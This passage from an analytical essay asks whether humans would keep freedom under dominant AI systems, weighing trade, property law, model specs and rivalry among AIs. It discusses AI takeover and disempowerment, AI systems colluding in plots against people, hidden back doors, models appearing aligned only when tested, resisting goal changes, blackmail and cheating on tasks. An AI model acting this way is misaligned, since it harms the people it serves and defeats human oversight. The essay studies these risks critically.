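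Rights could also make AI systems rich enough to buy weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on AI systems improving themselves without human oversight, and punish violations severely. They accept that rights would not restrain a system that could defeat humanity with little effort or loss and had no use for human labour.

Studies of people offer encouraging evidence that trade promotes peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But AI systems may not respond to incentives in the same way.

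The model also treats humanity as a single player, but AI systems could keep their contracts with most people and refuse to deal with the rest, including opaque people, because losing a few trading partners would hardly reduce the value of peace. A disruptive person might be in danger from both the AI systems and the human majority, which would not want a saboteur to put its profitable peace at risk.

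### Whether the law would cover people

AI systems might also uphold a law that protects people even if people did no useful work. Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law To Values*, argues that it matters less whether AI systems share people's values than whether they share a law that keeps the peace. Guive, in *The case for AI property rights*, explains why AI systems might uphold such a law. The other 49 American states could amend the constitution and seize everything in Alaska, which is worth roughly 1 trillion dollars. Guive thinks they don't, mainly because nobody would feel that their property was safe afterwards. AI systems that owned property would have the same reason not to rob people.

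The smaller people's share of wealth, the safer they might be from robbery by AI systems. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that people own 1 per cent of all wealth and AI systems own the rest. If the systems seized the human share and divided it in proportion to what they already had, each would become about 1 per cent richer. A system would lose by taking part if the seizure raised its own chance of later losing everything by more than about 1 percentage point. If people owned only a thousandth of all wealth, that threshold would fall to about 0.1 points.

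The objection is that AI systems might be able to rob people without putting their own property at risk. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that nobody calls a farmer a thief for taking eggs from a hen. AI systems could respect one another's property and ignore human claims without contradiction. They might also judge each other's honesty by inspecting one another's minds rather than by how they treated people. The same page imagines a city whose laws give mice most of the property and the power to make all the big decisions, and argues that the human residents would soon be in charge despite those laws.

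Guive replies that neural networks are hard to inspect and that AI systems will probably join human institutions gradually. Amazon is far more sophisticated than someone selling ice cream on a beach, but it doesn't rob the ice cream seller, because both belong to the same legal system. Guive considers nineteenth-century Tasmania the most plausible case in which total expropriation served the conquerors' interests. There, a powerful society suddenly met a much weaker one, and the two had no common legal system.

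*Might law save us from uncaring AI?* argues that law is stable when most of the power in a society is ready to side with the victim of any attack, and when nobody can easily organise a majority to do otherwise. A clear line between two groups makes organising such a majority easier, because everyone can guess where the attack will stop. The essay therefore recommends a wide mixture of AI systems and human–AI combinations under one set of laws. This conflicts with part of Salib and Goldstein's proposal, which would deny AI systems some rights that people have, including rights to privacy and reproduction, and impose special duties on them. Those rules might make AI systems safer, but they would also draw a clear line between AI systems and people, which could later make it easier to exclude one group from the law's protection.

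People could also keep secure property and still lose much of their influence. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* describes a "peaceful human disempowerment", in which people lose much of their share of wealth and decision-making without violence. Salib and Goldstein note that foreign companies and immigrants can often enforce contracts in places where they can't vote, and people in an AI-dominated world might be in a similar position. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that people could lose their property too, because an advanced AI could surely find a legally binding way to make them sign everything away.

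Reliable property law would protect many people who are opaque to AI systems, since homeowners can keep their houses without revealing their intentions. Someone without the right documents would be less secure. Disruptive people would keep their belongings, but property law alone gives nobody the right to protest or to switch off a machine. Property law would reduce domination only if people could enforce it against AI systems and those systems could not rewrite it at will.

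### Sparing people at almost no cost

AI systems that needed neither workers nor laws might still leave people alone because doing so would barely slow them down or reduce their resources. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay AI systems' industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually obtain.

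Yudkowsky replies in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that being rich does not make anyone generous. The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault would not send a stranger $77 on request. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks wealth alone would make an AI generous. But rich people do give to causes they care about, and an AI that cared even slightly about people could have enough reason to make such a small sacrifice.

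*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that training on human writing might lead AI systems to care about humanity's survival. People would probably want to save a civilisation of intelligent octopuses if doing so took almost no resources. In this scenario, humanity could survive and even flourish, but only within the resources that AI systems allotted to it. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin is less confident that sparing people would continue to take so few resources. Levin expects a takeover to cause either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, because people would fight back.

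Keeping people alive may take few resources, but AI systems could stand to lose far more by allowing some freedoms. Suppose that letting people study AI gave them a one-in-a-million chance of building a rival that captured half of everything. The expected loss would be 5 parts in 10 million, about 1,100 times the loss from leaving the Earth its sunlight. A civilisation willing to give up that sunlight could therefore still ban AI research.

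The ban need not affect most people as long as building a rival AI takes a large data centre. If a laptop and a good idea were enough, inspectors would have to watch everybody, and a recluse who worked in private would again look suspicious.

Toleration that takes few resources would therefore extend to harmless people, including opaque ones, as long as the system didn't need to know what they were thinking. It would not extend to anyone whose project threatened the system. Everyone would still be dominated, because they would be free only with the system's permission, much like Minsky's pets.

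### What developers tell their models to do

Developers could try to train models to respect human freedom instead of hoping that some concern for people emerges by accident. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, a document that guides how it trains its models. Passages quoted in the discussion of *On Owning Galaxies* bear on several parts of the argument about autonomy:

- Models should not pursue self-preservation, evade shutdown, or accumulate computing power, data or other resources as aims of their own.
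- They should never facilitate mass surveillance or the creation of cyber, biological or nuclear weapons.
- They should not act as "an enforcer of laws or morality", for example through whistleblowing or vigilantism.

A model that followed the first rule would have much less reason to act against people who might switch it off. The ban on mass surveillance could protect disruptive people, because a government or an AI system has to find them before it can suppress them. It could also protect opaque people from pressure to make themselves easier to read. The third rule would stop a model from punishing a protester on its own initiative, but it might also stop a model in a government office from reporting an illegal crackdown.

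Scott Alexander, one of the writers the essay criticises, argues in the comments that future AI systems may follow such documents in the spirit their developers intended, much as a good remote worker would. Laws and money could then survive the arrival of superintelligence, partly because nobody would have time to replace them. Alexander also doubts that a chief executive could secretly rewrite the rules to seize power, because too many employees, shareholders and officials would object. Another commenter replies that a whole company might use its AI against everyone else, and that companies have lied about their conduct before.

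The essay's pessimists make a more basic objection that training a model to behave well in conversations may not make it want to follow the rules. A model might obey in situations that resemble its training, then behave differently when it has a real opportunity to escape or take control. They point out that models still cheat on programming tasks. One reply is that training accidentally rewarded this kind of cheating, and that models otherwise generally follow the spec.

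Tests give both sides some support. In Anthropic's experiment with the executive Kyle, direct instructions made blackmail less common but did not stop it. Salib and Goldstein also cite evaluations in which models resisted attempts to change their goals, or appeared aligned only while being tested. Researchers could test respect for human freedom more directly by putting a model in charge of a marketplace, telling it to ban a harmless critic, and measuring how often it refuses.

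Even perfect compliance would do little to prevent structural exclusion, which can happen without any model breaking a rule. People would also still depend on whoever wrote the rules. Publishing the rules lets outsiders notice and criticise changes, but it doesn't give the people affected the power to stop them.

### Rival AI systems

People would depend less on any one developer or system if they could turn to another. A translator banned from one marketplace could sell her work through a rival. An AI system that benefited from a competitor's difficulties might shelter that competitor's dissidents, just as governments sometimes shelter one another's exiles. Opaque people could benefit too, since a system that learned to judge them well would gain workers and customers whom its rivals had turned away. If people could move freely between several independent systems, no single system could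 interfere with them at will, so rivalry could reduce domination as well as mistreatment.

This protection depends on the systems staying independent. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns that one AI might defeat its competitors, or that several might merge. A coalition would be easier to organise if a few systems held most of the power. Suppose each system invited to join a plot against people has a 5 per cent chance of exposing it. A plot that needs three systems would then have an 86 per cent chance of staying secret, and one that needs 50 would have an 8 per cent chance.

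The number of AI programs is a poor guide to the number of independent parties. A million copies of one model that all work towards the same end would count as one party to any plot. People might believe they had a million AI systems to choose from when they had only three independent ones.

Guive gives two reasons why even very intelligent systems could fail to agree. They may be unable to reveal their true strength without losing an advantage, and they may be unable to bind their future selves. They could try to solve the second problem by jointly designing a "treaty bot", an AI that enforces their agreement, but one of them might hide a back door in it. Better coordination would make such failures less common but might not eliminate them.

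There is little evidence about how powerful rival systems would behave. The agents that cooperated in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face all belonged to OpenAI, so the incident is better evidence of collusion among one company's systems than between competitors' systems. Rivalry could also turn into open conflict, in which AI systems might restrict anyone who could help an enemy. Opaque people would be especially at risk, because they could not prove which side they were on. One side might still protect a disruptive person, but probably only while the disruption hurt the other side.

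### Human unpredictability as something to value

An AI system might value people because it can't fully predict them. Watching a person choose between two options gives it 1 bit of information if both are equally likely, but an average of only 0.08 bits if it is already 99 per cent sure what the person will do. People may also add variety, since studies have found that language models' ideas are more alike than people's. Salib and Goldstein mention the more speculative possibility that AI systems trained on human writing will simply prefer to have people perform certain tasks.

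Not all surprises are useful, however. A fair coin toss also gives 1 bit of information, but obtaining random bits would not be a reason to preserve a civilisation. To have a reason to leave people free because they are unpredictable, an AI system would need to value what they discovered or created, or value human variety for its own sake.

Even an AI system that is curious about people might not need many of them. A random sample of 1,000 is enough to estimate how common an opinion is to within about 3 percentage points, and billions more people would add little precision. The system could keep a small population for observation, as a zoo keeps a rare species. It might also interfere with them constantly, because experiments are often the best way to learn how someone would respond to a new situation.

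An AI system with the goal of learning what people do on their own would have a reason to give whole societies considerable freedom. Some kinds of variety would be hard to produce in captivity, because a new musical style or political movement may develop only when many people can choose their own projects and meet whomever they like. If the system kept intervening, it would learn more about its own influence than about human creativity.

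Opaque people could benefit most from such a system, since they would be the most likely to surprise it. It would have less reason to tolerate people who might disrupt its plans. For example, it could let a dissident publish essays demanding its shutdown, and read them with interest, while preventing anyone who agreed with them from gaining the means to shut it down.
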